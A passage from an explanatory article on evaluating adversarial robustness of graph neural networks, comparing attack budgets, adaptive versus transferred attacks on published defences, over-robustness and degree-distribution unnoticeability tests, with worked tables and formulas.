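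The plots for global attacks show the difference in accuracy between each of six defences and an undefended GCN at every budget. They leave out the seventh defence, SVD-GCN, because its accuracy was so low. Where a curve crosses zero, the defence and the GCN swap ranks. Almost half of the defences did worse than the GCN. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features, kept some advantage on Citeseer but was not as strong on Cora-ML, so its value depends on the graph as well as the budget.

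### What a table at one budget can establish

A table with a single budget can show that one attack did more damage than another on the same model, graph and targets, or that a defence fails at that budget. Because an attacker may leave flips unused, a perturbed graph found with a 5% budget is also allowed at 10%, so its adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the model's robustness at every larger budget. The bound may not hold at smaller budgets, which may not allow all the flips.

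A ranking at one budget doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and very small or very large budgets can hide real differences. When Geisler and colleagues ran a projected gradient attack against a GCN on Cora-ML, five of the seven losses they tried left accuracies within 0.6 points of each other at a budget of 1%. With a reported error of about 0.3 points, those results were hardly enough to rank the five losses. At a budget of 25%, the accuracies for the same five were spread over 6.6 points.

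When the budget is large, even weaker attacks succeed almost everywhere. Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with SGA on single nodes in ogbn-arxiv, setting each budget relative to the node's degree.

| Budget (% of degree) | PR-BCD | SGA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 100% | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

With a 25% budget, PR-BCD misled the GCN on far more nodes than the other attack did, but with a 100% budget the two look about equally effective. The target nodes also differed somewhat between budgets, because smaller budgets excluded nodes with few links.

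Adding clean accuracy to the table helps a lot when comparing defences. On Products, the clean and 5% columns show that the ranking of the GCN and the Soft Median with GDC reverses somewhere between those budgets. They don't show where, so a reader who expects an attacker to change 2% of the links would need a result near that budget to choose between the two.

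## Why do results differ even when the stated budget is the same?

A budget limits how many edges an attacker may flip. It does not determine how well the attacker chooses them, whether the model is retrained on the altered graph, or how the experimenters tuned the model.

### Seven defences against better-informed attackers

The main evidence comes from Mujkanovic and colleagues, who sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in a category, before running any experiments. They tested these on two citation networks, randomly splitting the nodes of each five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test.

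The researchers tested each defence against adaptive attacks and attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. The table shows how they adapted the attacks to each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between papers that share no words | Considers only links that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | Favours links that survive the simplification |
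| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph during training | Uses several models trained with different random seeds |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered features | Starts from flips that worked against ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Ignores links between dissimilar nodes | Keeps gradients for the ignored links |
| RobustGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain features | Almost none; a direct gradient attack works |
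| Soft Median with GDC | Gives less weight to unusual neighbours | Computes distances to all nodes, not only neighbours |

Measured robustness was 40% lower on average under the adaptive attacks, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Robustness here is a score that combines results over all budgets (an area under the curve), not accuracy at any one budget. For global attacks, the score counts only how far accuracy exceeds that of a model that ignores links. If a defence's lead over such a model shrank from ten points to six at every budget, the score would fall by 40%, but accuracy would fall by only four points.

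Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that the original papers overstated robustness by roughly 40%. This is an extrapolation, because they compared their adaptive attacks with their own transfer attacks, not with the published results. Their global transfer attacks were probably stronger than usual, since at each budget they transferred whichever attack had damaged a GCN the most.

Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under global attack. Poor settings don't explain this, because Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the GCN and the defences for robustness, and the tuning improved most of the defences. The comparison may even favour the defences, since several research groups had already developed attacks specifically for the GCN.

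### How the attack on SVD-GCN worked

SVD-GCN breaks the adjacency matrix down into patterns and keeps the 50 that explain the most of it. These patterns tend to preserve links around well-connected nodes, but a single link between two nodes with few connections mostly disappears, which is why the filter removes most of Nettack's flips.

An ordinary gradient attack also struggles, because a tiny change to the graph can greatly change the gradients of the decomposition. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided computing these gradients by estimating how much of each flip would survive. If v₁ to v₅₀ are the vectors that describe the 50 patterns, they form the matrix

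P = Σₖ vₖvₖᵀ

and give a flip between nodes i and j the weight

Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2.

Each diagonal entry Pⱼⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change involving node j remains after the filter. The entries add up to 50, the number of patterns, and the graph has 2,485 nodes, so the average entry is 0.02. A flip between two average nodes therefore loses about 98% of its effect. If two well-connected nodes have entries of 0.6 and 0.4, a flip between them has a weight of 0.5. By this estimate, it changes the filtered graph 25 times as much as a flip between average nodes, although both use one unit of the budget.

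To choose flips, the attack replaces the filtered version of the altered graph with

LRA(A) + (A′ − A) ∘ W,

where LRA is the filter and ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. They also adapted Nettack by adding log W to its score for each flip, which penalises flips that the filter would remove. The approximation only guided the search, and they tested the resulting graphs on the complete defence.

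With a budget of 5% of the edges, the best adaptive evasion attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 9%, below the 14% or so expected from random guessing among the seven classes. Even FGA, which computes a single gradient and was weak against the other defences, did well against SVD-GCN, so knowing which links would survive mattered more than using a sophisticated search.

Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to get a first working attack on SVD-GCN, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. Most defence papers had instead used flips transferred from Nettack or Metattack, often without saying that the attacks were transferred.

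### Evasion and poisoning at the same budget

The main figure in Mujkanovic and colleagues' study uses a budget of 5% of the edges for evasion but only 2.5% for poisoning. They don't explain the difference. They may have chosen a smaller budget for poisoning because it does more damage per flip, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The best poisoning attack left SVD-GCN with 24% accuracy, compared with 9% for evasion, but because the budgets differ, these results can't show which setting is more harmful.

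A dataset's name can also be misleading. Mujkanovic and colleagues call their graph Cora-ML, but its 5,069 edges and 1,433 features match the largest component of Cora. Their budgets of 5% and 2.5% are therefore 253 and 126 flips, far fewer than the same percentages would give on the real Cora-ML.

Ngo and colleagues compared results at equal budgets. They computed the flips for each target once, tested the existing model on the altered graph, then retrained the model on that graph and tested it again. The table shows how often one flip misled the model on the target.

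| Model and graph | Attack | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Cora | Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% |
| GCN, Citeseer | Nettack | 28.1% | 36.4% |
| GCN, PubMed | Nettack | 33.7% | 34.1% |
| RUNG, Squirrel | FGA | 1.9% | 20.5% |
| RUNG, Chameleon | FGA | 0.9% | 16.4% |

The RUNG defence gives little or no weight to links between nodes with very different features. It looks almost immune in the evasion setting, but not after retraining on the same altered graph.

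Ngo and colleagues describe poisoning as generally easier to defend against than evasion. They point out that defences reduced Nettack's average success rate from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning, but only from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion. Their averages over all seven attacks suggest otherwise, at least with a budget of one flip. The average success rate was higher in poisoning than in evasion for 36 of 41 combinations of a defence and a graph, and lower for only three.

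Some of the extra errors may not come from the attack. The targets are nodes that the first model classified correctly, some of them only narrowly, and retraining can change a few of those predictions even if the graph stays the same. Retraining on the clean graph would show how many, but the benchmark's procedure doesn't include this step. In the poisoning tests of GNNGuard on Squirrel, four attacks produced the same error rate, 35.7%, at every budget from one flip to five, which suggests that something other than the flips caused those errors.

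However, these tests probably understate what a poisoning attacker could do, because the flips were chosen without accounting for retraining. Metattack and Meta-PGD do account for it by computing gradients through the training process, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that such attacks almost always did more damage than flips transferred from evasion attacks.

Results can also depend on the random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues first found flips against ProGNN that worked only if the retrained model used the same seed as the model they had attacked. They largely solved this by computing the flips on several models with different seeds.

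### Why did the 2026 benchmark find so little difference?

Ngo and colleagues reported marginal differences between direct and transferred PR-BCD attacks, based on only two defences, RobustGCN and ElasticGNN. The table shows the misclassification rates on Cora in the evasion setting.

| Flips per target | ElasticGNN, fixed GCN | ElasticGNN, direct | RobustGCN, fixed GCN | RobustGCN, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
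| 1 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 32.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 32.0% | 30.7% | 58.0% | 49.3% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 37.9% | 62.0% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 44.8% | 45.5% | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| 5 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 64.9% | 62.9% |

Against RobustGCN, the attack that used the defence's own gradients did worse than the attack that knew nothing about the defence, by 8.7 points with two flips. An attacker who knows the defence can also try the transferred flips, so the direct search must have missed better flips. Mujkanovic and colleagues guard against this by keeping the strongest result from all their attacks, including transfers.

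The small local budgets don't explain the disagreement well, because Mujkanovic and colleagues also found large gaps in local attacks, where a budget of 100% of the degree meant one to five flips for many targets. However, those gaps don't isolate the effect of adapting the attack, because their local transfer attack was always Nettack, while the adaptive result was the best of several algorithms, including brute-force search. Ngo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using PR-BCD for both the transfer and adaptive attacks.

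The choice of defences explains more. RobustGCN was the weakest defence in the benchmark on homophilic graphs, with an average misclassification rate of 28.8% at one flip and 55.6% at five. If a defence lets most transferred flips through, an attacker gains little by adapting to it. SVD-GCN and GNNGuard discard many of those flips, so an attacker could gain more by adapting to them, but Ngo and colleagues didn't run PR-BCD directly on either.

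In a small additional experiment, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on a filtering defence, their Cosine-GCN, which is a version of Jaccard-GCN for continuous features. On ogbn-arxiv, Cosine-GCN had some advantage over a GCN when they transferred the flips, but did slightly worse than the GCN when they attacked it directly. This was a global attack with a single random seed, but it shows that the same algorithm can be more effective when it has access to the defence.

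Attacks called "adaptive" also differ in how much effort went into tailoring them to the defence. Giving Nettack the defence's weights rarely made it stronger, but changing its search to avoid links the defence filters out made it much stronger. Geisler and colleagues had attacked their Soft Median defence directly, and Mujkanovic and colleagues reduced its measured robustness further with a more tailored attack. Ngo and colleagues left out such tailored attacks because they wanted to model attackers who don't know the defence.

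The two studies are therefore compatible, because the benchmark shows only that running PR-BCD directly on two particular defences added little. It does not show that adaptive attacks are unnecessary. This matters most for GNNGuard, which the benchmark ranks as the best defence on homophilic graphs, with an average misclassification rate of 5% under evasion attacks limited to one flip. None of those attacks was designed for GNNGuard. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that successful attacks on it used unusual flips, with more deletions and more links between nodes with similar features.

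### How the experimenters tuned the model

Two models with the same name can differ in their number of layers, learning rate and way of combining neighbours. Many studies of attacks use one fixed configuration, but Ngo and colleagues selected the configuration most accurate on the clean validation nodes for each data split, as someone deploying the model would. They tried 2,187 configurations for a GCN alone, and model selection accounted for more than three quarters of their 453,461 training runs.

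In the poisoning setting, SGA's success rate against GIN, another standard GNN, was 15.27 points higher with the selected configurations than with a fixed one, averaged over all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer. On PubMed, the increase was about six points.

Tuning can strengthen some attacks and weaken others. With five flips per target on Cora, it raised SGA's success against GIN by 20.8 points and lowered the naive baseline's by 14.7. The gap between the two attacks therefore changed by more than 35 points, although the budget, graph and attack algorithms stayed the same. On PubMed, tuning often made GraphSAGE harder to attack. Across all the comparisons, the average absolute change was about five points.

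Results can also depend on whether a model is tuned for accuracy or for robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned a GCN for robustness. It had 64 hidden units instead of 16, and during training it randomly switched off 90% of them instead of 50%. A defence may seem to help only because it was compared with a GCN that had not been tuned for robustness.

### When a naive attack wins

The naive baseline in the benchmark, L¹D-RND, doesn't need a surrogate model. For each flip, it chooses at random whether to add or remove a link:

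- To add a link, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the one with the highest degree.
- To remove a link, it draws a sample of the target's neighbours and cuts off the one whose neighbourhood has the largest total feature values.

Across 45 combinations of three homophilic graphs, three defences and five budgets, this baseline had the highest success rate in 19 for evasion and 18 for poisoning.

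These results may reflect a mismatch between the more complex attacks and the defences more than a lack of progress in attacks. The gradient attacks selected flips to mislead an undefended model, and a defence may discard exactly those flips. The baseline's links to well-connected nodes don't follow the same pattern. Ngo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they also see the results as a reason to doubt the progress of more complex attacks.

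The baseline's success also varies greatly between defences. Across evasion and poisoning, it came first in 26 of 30 settings against GRAND, but it came last on average against GCN-Jaccard (also called Jaccard-GCN). In evasion with one flip against GNNGuard on PubMed, it misled the model on 6.5% of the targets, while the six other attacks misled it on at most 4.3%. This lead is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. Still, if a partly random method can match the best optimised attack, there may well be more damaging flips that none of the attacks found.

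A success rate of zero can be misleading too. On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions at any budget, because the defence had removed every link in the graph. An attacker who can only change links cannot affect a model that ignores them all, but the model also loses any useful information they contained.

### What common rules can and can't fix

The 2021 Graph Robustness Benchmark sets the same limits on changed edges or injected nodes for everyone on its leaderboards, but Ngo and colleagues note that it mainly tests global evasion attacks and leaves out poisoning, attacks on chosen nodes and the distinction between homophilic and heterophilic graphs. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, it also tests only transfer attacks. A defence like SVD-GCN could therefore do well on the leaderboard and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

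Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their own attacks as a minimum test for new defences. When they tested each model on the graphs made to attack the other models, the attack designed for a given model was still the most damaging to it in 15 of 16 cases. A new defence that fails on one of these graphs is not robust at that budget, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is robust. They report that SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test if the collection had not included the graphs designed to break it.

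## When is a budget large enough to change the correct answer?

A budget equal to the target node's degree is often large enough to change the correct answer. Every robustness figure depends on the assumption that the attack leaves the true label unchanged, so that any new prediction is an error. But if enough of a node's neighbours change, another class may become the better answer, and a model that switches to it is right. Gosch and colleagues tested this assumption on random graphs, where they could calculate the best answer, and found that a few edge flips make it false for many nodes.

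### How many false links reverse the evidence?

Suppose a graph has two equally common classes, A and B. Two nodes of the same class have a link with probability p, and two nodes of different classes have one with a smaller probability q. A link to a node in A is then p/q times as probable for a node in A as for a node in B. On a logarithmic scale, each neighbour in A adds log(p/q) to the evidence for A, and each neighbour in B subtracts the same amount. For a node with a neighbours in A and b in B,

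evidence for A = F + (a − b) log(p/q),

where F is the evidence from the node's own features. A is the more probable class if the total is positive.

The formula leaves out absent links, which carry very little evidence in a sparse graph. With the probabilities Gosch and colleagues used, p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, one flip shifts the evidence by 1.435 according to the formula and by 1.440 if absent links are included.

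If an attacker adds k links to nodes in B, the evidence for A falls by k log(p/q). B becomes the more probable class when

k > a − b + F/log(p/q).

Deleting a link to a node in A lowers the evidence by the same amount as adding a link to a node in B, and Gosch and colleagues prove that no other flip lowers it more. The formula therefore gives the smallest budget that reverses the most probable class, whichever kind of flip the attacker uses.

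Without feature evidence, F is zero and the values of p and q don't matter. If a fraction h of the node's d neighbours are in A, then a − b = (2h − 1)d, so the attacker has to flip slightly more than (2h − 1)d links. That is 100% of the degree if all the neighbours are in A and 60% if four fifths are. Feature evidence raises the required fraction of the degree by F/(d log(p/q)), which makes the most difference at nodes with few links.

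| Degree | 80% of neighbours in A, no features | All neighbours in A, no features | All neighbours in A, F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 flips (80%) | 6 flips (120%) | 7 flips (140%) |
| 10 | 7 flips (70%) | 11 flips (110%) | 12 flips (120%) |
| 20 | 13 flips (65%) | 21 flips (105%) | 22 flips (110%) |

The last column shows the budget of d + 2 from the Nettack experiments. In this model, that budget can reverse the correct answer even for a node whose neighbours all have the same label and whose features moderately support that label.

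The 80% column matches the earlier example of a model that averages over neighbours, where a clean average of 0.8 also took 4, 7 and 13 false links to overturn. If the scores in that example only reflected the neighbours' classes, the model would change its prediction exactly when the evidence came to favour a different class, and the change should not count as a failure.

### How often do common budgets go too far?

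Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes with two classes. They chose p and q so that an average node had about three neighbours of its own class and fewer than one of the other, as in Cora. Each class's features followed a normal distribution, with the two centres K standard deviations apart. The average feature evidence for the correct class is then K²/2, so F = 2 in the table above corresponds to K = 2.

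For each value of K, they generated ten graphs and added a new node to each one 1,000 times. They then linked the new node to nodes of the other class until they had used the whole budget, and checked whether the new node's most probable class had changed. They checked this with the Bayes classifier, which uses the process that generated the graph to work out the most probable class and always picks it. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changed.

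| Budget per node | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 flips | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 flips | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 flips | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree + 2 | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *50.8%* | *68.4%* | *83.4%* | *92.6%* | *99.3%* |

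Each percentage is the share of nodes that have at least one altered graph within the budget on which the original label is no longer the best answer. At K = 1 and a budget of three flips, that share is 46.8%. The original label is still the best answer on many other graphs within the same budget, including those in which the attacker adds links to nodes of the target's own class.

The formula explains why a budget equal to the degree leaves the correct answer unchanged for some nodes at K = 0.1, where the features carry almost no information about the class. If all d neighbours share the target's class, d false links exactly balance them, and the slight evidence from the features decides the answer. With two more flips, the correct answer changes for every node.

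At K = 5, the features identify the class almost perfectly, so false links rarely matter. The problem is therefore greatest on graphs where links are useful, which are also where people have the most reason to use a GNN.

### Predictions that stay the same for too long

If an attack changes the correct answer, a model that keeps its original prediction is wrong. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. If the model and the Bayes classifier agree on the clean graph, an attack has four possible outcomes.

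| | Most probable class is the same | Most probable class has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its prediction** | Correct | Over-robust |
| **Model changes its prediction** | Fooled by the attack | Correct |

An ordinary robustness test compares every prediction with the original label. When the perturbation has changed the correct answer (the right-hand column), the test therefore counts over-robust predictions as successes and justified changes as errors.

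To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count the flips a prediction survives and divide by the node's degree. They average this over all test nodes, then repeat the calculation but stop counting at each node when its most probable class changes. Suppose a model keeps its prediction for a node of degree 5 through all five flips in the budget, but the fourth flip changes the node's most probable class. Three of the five flips count as real robustness, so 40% of the measured robustness is over-robustness.

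With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the target node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness under a deliberately weak attack. The attack linked the target to nodes of the other class with the most similar features, which a GCN barely distinguishes from genuine neighbours. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%, because the GCN's predictions changed sooner.

A model that ignores links never changes its prediction when links are changed, so it shows how large over-robustness can get. At K = 0.1, over-robustness made up 43% of such a model's measured robustness to the weak attack, and all the GNNs came close to that level. This is one reason to be wary of a defence that scores well at a large budget, since it may be ignoring the graph.

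Combining a GNN's predictions with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, can reduce over-robustness. A GCN on its own uses the features of a node's neighbours but not their known labels. Adding label propagation lowered the GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing its accuracy on clean graphs.

They also prove that, for a newly added node, a model can be as accurate as possible without making either kind of error. The Bayes classifier does this because it changes its answer exactly when the most probable class changes.

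When the attack was strong, ordinary robustness scores ranked the models in the same order as scores that accounted for label changes, but the order could change considerably when the attack was weak. A ranking based on a strong attack is therefore somewhat reliable, even if the robustness scores themselves are too high.

### Does this apply to real graphs?

Nobody knows the rule that generated the labels in a real graph, so a model's predictions can't be checked against the Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues could only look for similar behaviour. They attacked a GCN on Cora-ML by linking each target to nodes from a single wrong class, again choosing nodes with similar features. Most predictions stayed the same after several times as many flips as the target had links. For targets with one link, the median number of flips withstood was more than ten.

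They suspect over-robustness in the quarter of predictions that lasted longest, but the experiment cannot distinguish over-robust predictions from those that were right not to change. Over-robustness is plausible because a paper with one genuine citation and ten false ones looks as if it belongs to the other subject. However, the text in Cora-ML is also informative, since a model without links still classifies about 60% of the papers correctly. Some papers may therefore have words clear enough to justify ignoring ten links.

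"The correct answer" can mean either a node's actual class or the best guess for someone who sees only the changed graph and takes every link as genuine. In the random graphs, each node gets its class before it gets any links, so a false link alters the best guess but not the class. Likewise, a paper on neural networks in a citation network is still about neural networks after someone adds ten false citations.

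Which meaning matters depends on the use. If a criminal buys links to creditworthy people, the lender wants the original prediction to hold, no matter how many links are bought. But if a criminal takes over an honest person's account and starts to use it differently, the lender wants the prediction to change. Gosch and colleagues have the second case in mind when they describe label propagation as a defence.

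In the first case, every error still does harm, but above a certain budget it is unreasonable to attribute the error to a flaw in the model, because no method that assumes the links are genuine could do better. The remedy is to detect false links or collect other evidence.

The difficulty disappears when a program can compute the correct answer for the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues give combinatorial optimisation as an example. If the task is to decide whether a graph has a route of a certain length, the experimenter can solve the problem for the altered graph and compare the model's output with the new answer.

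### Nettack's test of the degree distribution

One way to keep an attack from going too far is to require that the altered graph still resemble the original. Zügner and colleagues did this in 2018 by comparing degrees, which in many real networks roughly follow a power law: the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α). The test has five steps:

1. List the node degrees in the clean graph and in the altered graph, leaving out any below a chosen minimum, d_min.
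2. Estimate α for each list as 1 + n/Σ log(dᵢ/(d_min − ½)), where n is the number of degrees in the list.
3. Combine the two lists and estimate a single α for all the degrees.
4. Compute Λ, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using two separate power laws instead of one.
5. Accept the altered graph only if Λ is below about 0.004.

In the five-paper graph, papers 1 to 5 have degrees 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With d_min = 1, the estimated power-law exponent α is 1.75. Adding the false link between papers 1 and 5 raises their degrees to 3 and 2 and lowers the estimate to 1.65. Five nodes are too few for a meaningful test, but on a large graph, adding or removing one link changes α very little.

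The threshold of 0.004 is much stricter than the conventional 5% level, at which the two lists would count as different only if Λ exceeded 3.84. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for manipulation would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an attack, so they chose a threshold that Λ would exceed 95% of the time even for two samples from the same power law. Nettack applies the test to every candidate flip, which is fast because each flip changes only two degrees.

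However, similar degrees do not guarantee the same labels. Gosch and colleagues show this with a swap that removes a link between two nodes in A and a link between two nodes in B, then links each of the A nodes to a different one of the B nodes. No degree changes, so Λ is zero, but each of the four nodes has lost a neighbour of its own class and gained one of the other, which shifts the evidence by 2 log(p/q). Without feature evidence, two such swaps are enough to reverse the most probable class of a node with three neighbours, all from its own class. Repeating the swap across a homophilic graph makes it heterophilic without changing any degree.

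The test can also reject harmless changes. Adding many links between nodes of the same class strengthens the evidence for their labels but alters the degree distribution. Some real graphs do not follow a power law even before they are changed.

Mujkanovic and colleagues left the test out of their experiments for three reasons. The degree distribution is an arbitrary choice among the ways to tell two graphs apart. It also describes the whole graph, and its connection to the label of any one node is unclear. The test had barely hindered Metattack, so they regard it as little more than a weak extra defence.

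Zügner and colleagues had interpreted the same weak effect more favorably. Nettack still succeeded when it had to pass the test, and they took this as evidence that unnoticeable attacks are possible. Both readings are reasonable if the question is whether an attacker can avoid detection. But the objection about individual nodes is decisive for label preservation, because after the swap a graph can pass the test perfectly even though its labels no longer make sense.

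More recent experiments suggest that other tests of this kind are also easy to pass. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four measures on Cora: two that compare degree distributions, one that compares how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and one that compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours. They generated four times as many candidate links as the budget allowed, then picked the ones that kept a given measure lowest. This reduced the measures by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points.

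With this kind of selection, all four measures stayed near zero until the attacker had changed roughly 5% to 12% of the edges. Jo and colleagues used the conventional 5% significance level and found no statistically significant result until at least 10% of the edges had changed, which is twice the common budget of 5% of the edges. Some of these graphs might fail Nettack's stricter threshold with fewer changes.

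They propose training a GNN to recognise suspicious links instead. That may be a better way to find attacks, but it doesn't show whether a false link changes the best label, since a link can be easy to spot without changing the label, or well disguised and still change it.

### Limits at each node

Even a small global budget can change the best answer at some nodes if the attacker concentrates it. In the version of Cora that Gosch and colleagues use, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 263 flips. Five false links reverse the evidence at a node with four neighbours of its own class, if its features give no information about its class. The attacker could do this to 52 such nodes, or to about twice as many if each false link joined two targets from different classes.

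Limiting the number of flips at each node rules out the most extreme cases. Such a limit made the attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues much weaker on Cora-ML. Some of the errors the limit prevented may have been at nodes where the original label was no longer the best answer, but the experiment did not test this.

Under the formula, how tight such a limit has to be depends on the classes of a node's neighbours as well as their number. Suppose the attacker may flip edges at each node up to half its degree. A node with ten neighbours, eight of them from its own class, is safe, because reversing the evidence takes seven flips and the limit is five. If only six of the ten share its class, three flips are enough. A limit based on degree alone would be the same for both nodes, so protecting the second would make it much stricter than necessary for the first. Even one flip would have been enough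 to change the most probable class of 9.1% of the nodes in the random graphs with K = 1.

The limit also has to cover deletions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues restricted only how far a node's degree could rise, so an attacker could still remove genuine neighbours. In the random-graph model, removing a same-class neighbour weakens the evidence for the node's class as much as adding a false link does.

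### Measuring the noise of each link

Some false links disturb a GNN far more than others. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a score for this in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*. For a new link between target u and node v, the noise is

D(u, v)/√((dᵤ + 2)(dᵥ + 2)),

where dᵤ and dᵥ are the degrees before the attack. The square root reflects the weight that a GCN would give to the new neighbour. D(u, v) measures how much the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for the two nodes differ, using the cross-entropy −Σ pᵤ log pᵥ over the classes.

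Suppose the target has four links and the surrogate gives it a 90% probability of being in A and 10% of being in B. The table compares three possible false neighbours.

| Degree of new neighbour | Its probabilities for A and B | Weight | D(u, v) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 90% | 0.24 | 2.08 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 10%, 90% | 0.09 | 2.08 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 60%, 40% | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Each link costs one flip, but the first has almost four times as much noise as the third.

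Fang and colleagues use the score only to choose links. The budget is still a number of flips equal to the target's degree. On Cora, adding the noisiest links misled a GCN on 74.7% of the targets, compared with 90.4% for Nettack. Their best attack, which succeeded on 96.8%, used noise to shortlist links, then searched for the combination that most reduced the probability of the correct class. The simpler attack, which uses noise alone, calculates all the scores on the clean graph, so they don't reflect links it has already added. The method covers only link additions on homophilic graphs.

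The score could serve as a budget that limits total noise instead of the number of links. This would limit how much an attack disturbs a particular surrogate model, but it would not protect the true label. In the random-graph model, a false link to a node in B shifts the evidence by log(p/q) regardless of that node's features or degree. Gosch and colleagues prove the same for a second model in which well-connected nodes attract more links. An attacker could therefore reverse the most probable class while using little of the noise budget by picking well-connected nodes in B, or ones whose features resemble the target's.

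## How can results at different budgets be compared?

The most reliable way to compare models tested at different budgets is to plot each model's adversarial accuracy against the budget and compare the curves at the same budget. Researchers also summarize such a robustness curve as a single number, such as the area under it or the budget at which accuracy falls to a chosen level. The range of budgets used to compute the area, or the accuracy level chosen, can change which model ranks higher.

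Without the curves, results at different budgets can rank two models only if the model attacked with the larger budget has the higher accuracy. Suppose two papers use the same graph and targets, and model A has 64% accuracy at a budget of 5% of the edges while model B has 70% at 10%. A's accuracy at 10% can't be above 64%, because an attacker may leave flips unused, so B looks more robust at 10% if the attack on it was strong. If A instead had 70% at 5% and B had 64% at 10%, the results would not show which model is more robust at either budget.

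### Curves and envelopes

Mujkanovic and colleagues build each robustness curve from several attacks. At every budget, they keep the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at that budget or a smaller one, so the resulting envelope cannot rise as the budget grows. Here is an invented example with two attacks.

| Budget (% of edges) | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
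| 5% | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| 15% | 63% | 64% | 62% |

At 15%, both attacks do worse than attack 2 did at 10%, so the envelope stays at 62%, the result from the smaller budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues join the tested budgets with straight lines. In the example, the line passes through 68% accuracy at a budget of 7%, but the most damaging graph found within that budget is the one from 5%, so the attacks have shown only that accuracy at 7% is at most 72%. Testing more budgets narrows the difference between the line and this bound, and a greedy attack removes it by giving a result for every whole number of flips.

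### Area under the curve

The area under a robustness curve combines the results at all budgets into one number. This works well for the local attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues, which misled the models on nearly all targets by the largest budget, so the area measures how quickly the models failed as the budget grew. Global curves have no such endpoint, since accuracy keeps falling even at unrealistically large budgets.

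For global attacks, they therefore measure only the area above the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses each node's features and ignores the links. They call this the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

RAUC(c) = ∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a_MLP) db,

where c(b) is the model's accuracy at budget b, a_MLP is the accuracy of the MLP, and b₀ is the budget at which the curve falls to a_MLP. Beyond b₀, throwing away the whole graph would be a better defence than using the model.

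Consider two invented models on a graph where the MLP has an accuracy of 60%.

| Budget (% of edges) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 78% |
| 5% | 74% | 74% |
| 10% | 64% | 70% |
| 15% | 54% | 66% |

Between budgets of 0% and 5%, A's lead over the MLP shrinks from 24 points to 14. The average lead is 19 points, so the area is 19 × 5 = 95. B's lead shrinks from 18 points to 14, so its area is 16 × 5 = 80. The next table extends the calculation to larger budgets.

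| Budgets included | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 95 | 80 |
| 0% to 10% | 140 | 140 |
| 0% to 15% | 144 | 180 |

A has the larger area under its accuracy curve if the experiment stops at a budget of 5%, and B does if it continues to 15%. If it stops at 10%, the areas are equal because A's higher accuracy below 5% offsets B's higher accuracy between 5% and 10%.

A's accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of 12%, so its area of 144 is complete. B's accuracy is still 66% when the experiment ends, so its area of 180 is too small. If B's accuracy kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 60% at a budget of 22.5%, and the area would be 202.5.

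Mujkanovic and colleagues scale the relative area so that the MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy scores 100%. They introduced the measure to avoid choosing a maximum budget, but the scaling requires one because a perfect model never falls to the MLP's level. With a maximum of 15%, the perfect model's area in the example would be 40 × 15 = 600, so A would score 24% and B 30%. With a maximum of 5%, A would score 47.5% and B 40%.

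### What the area hides

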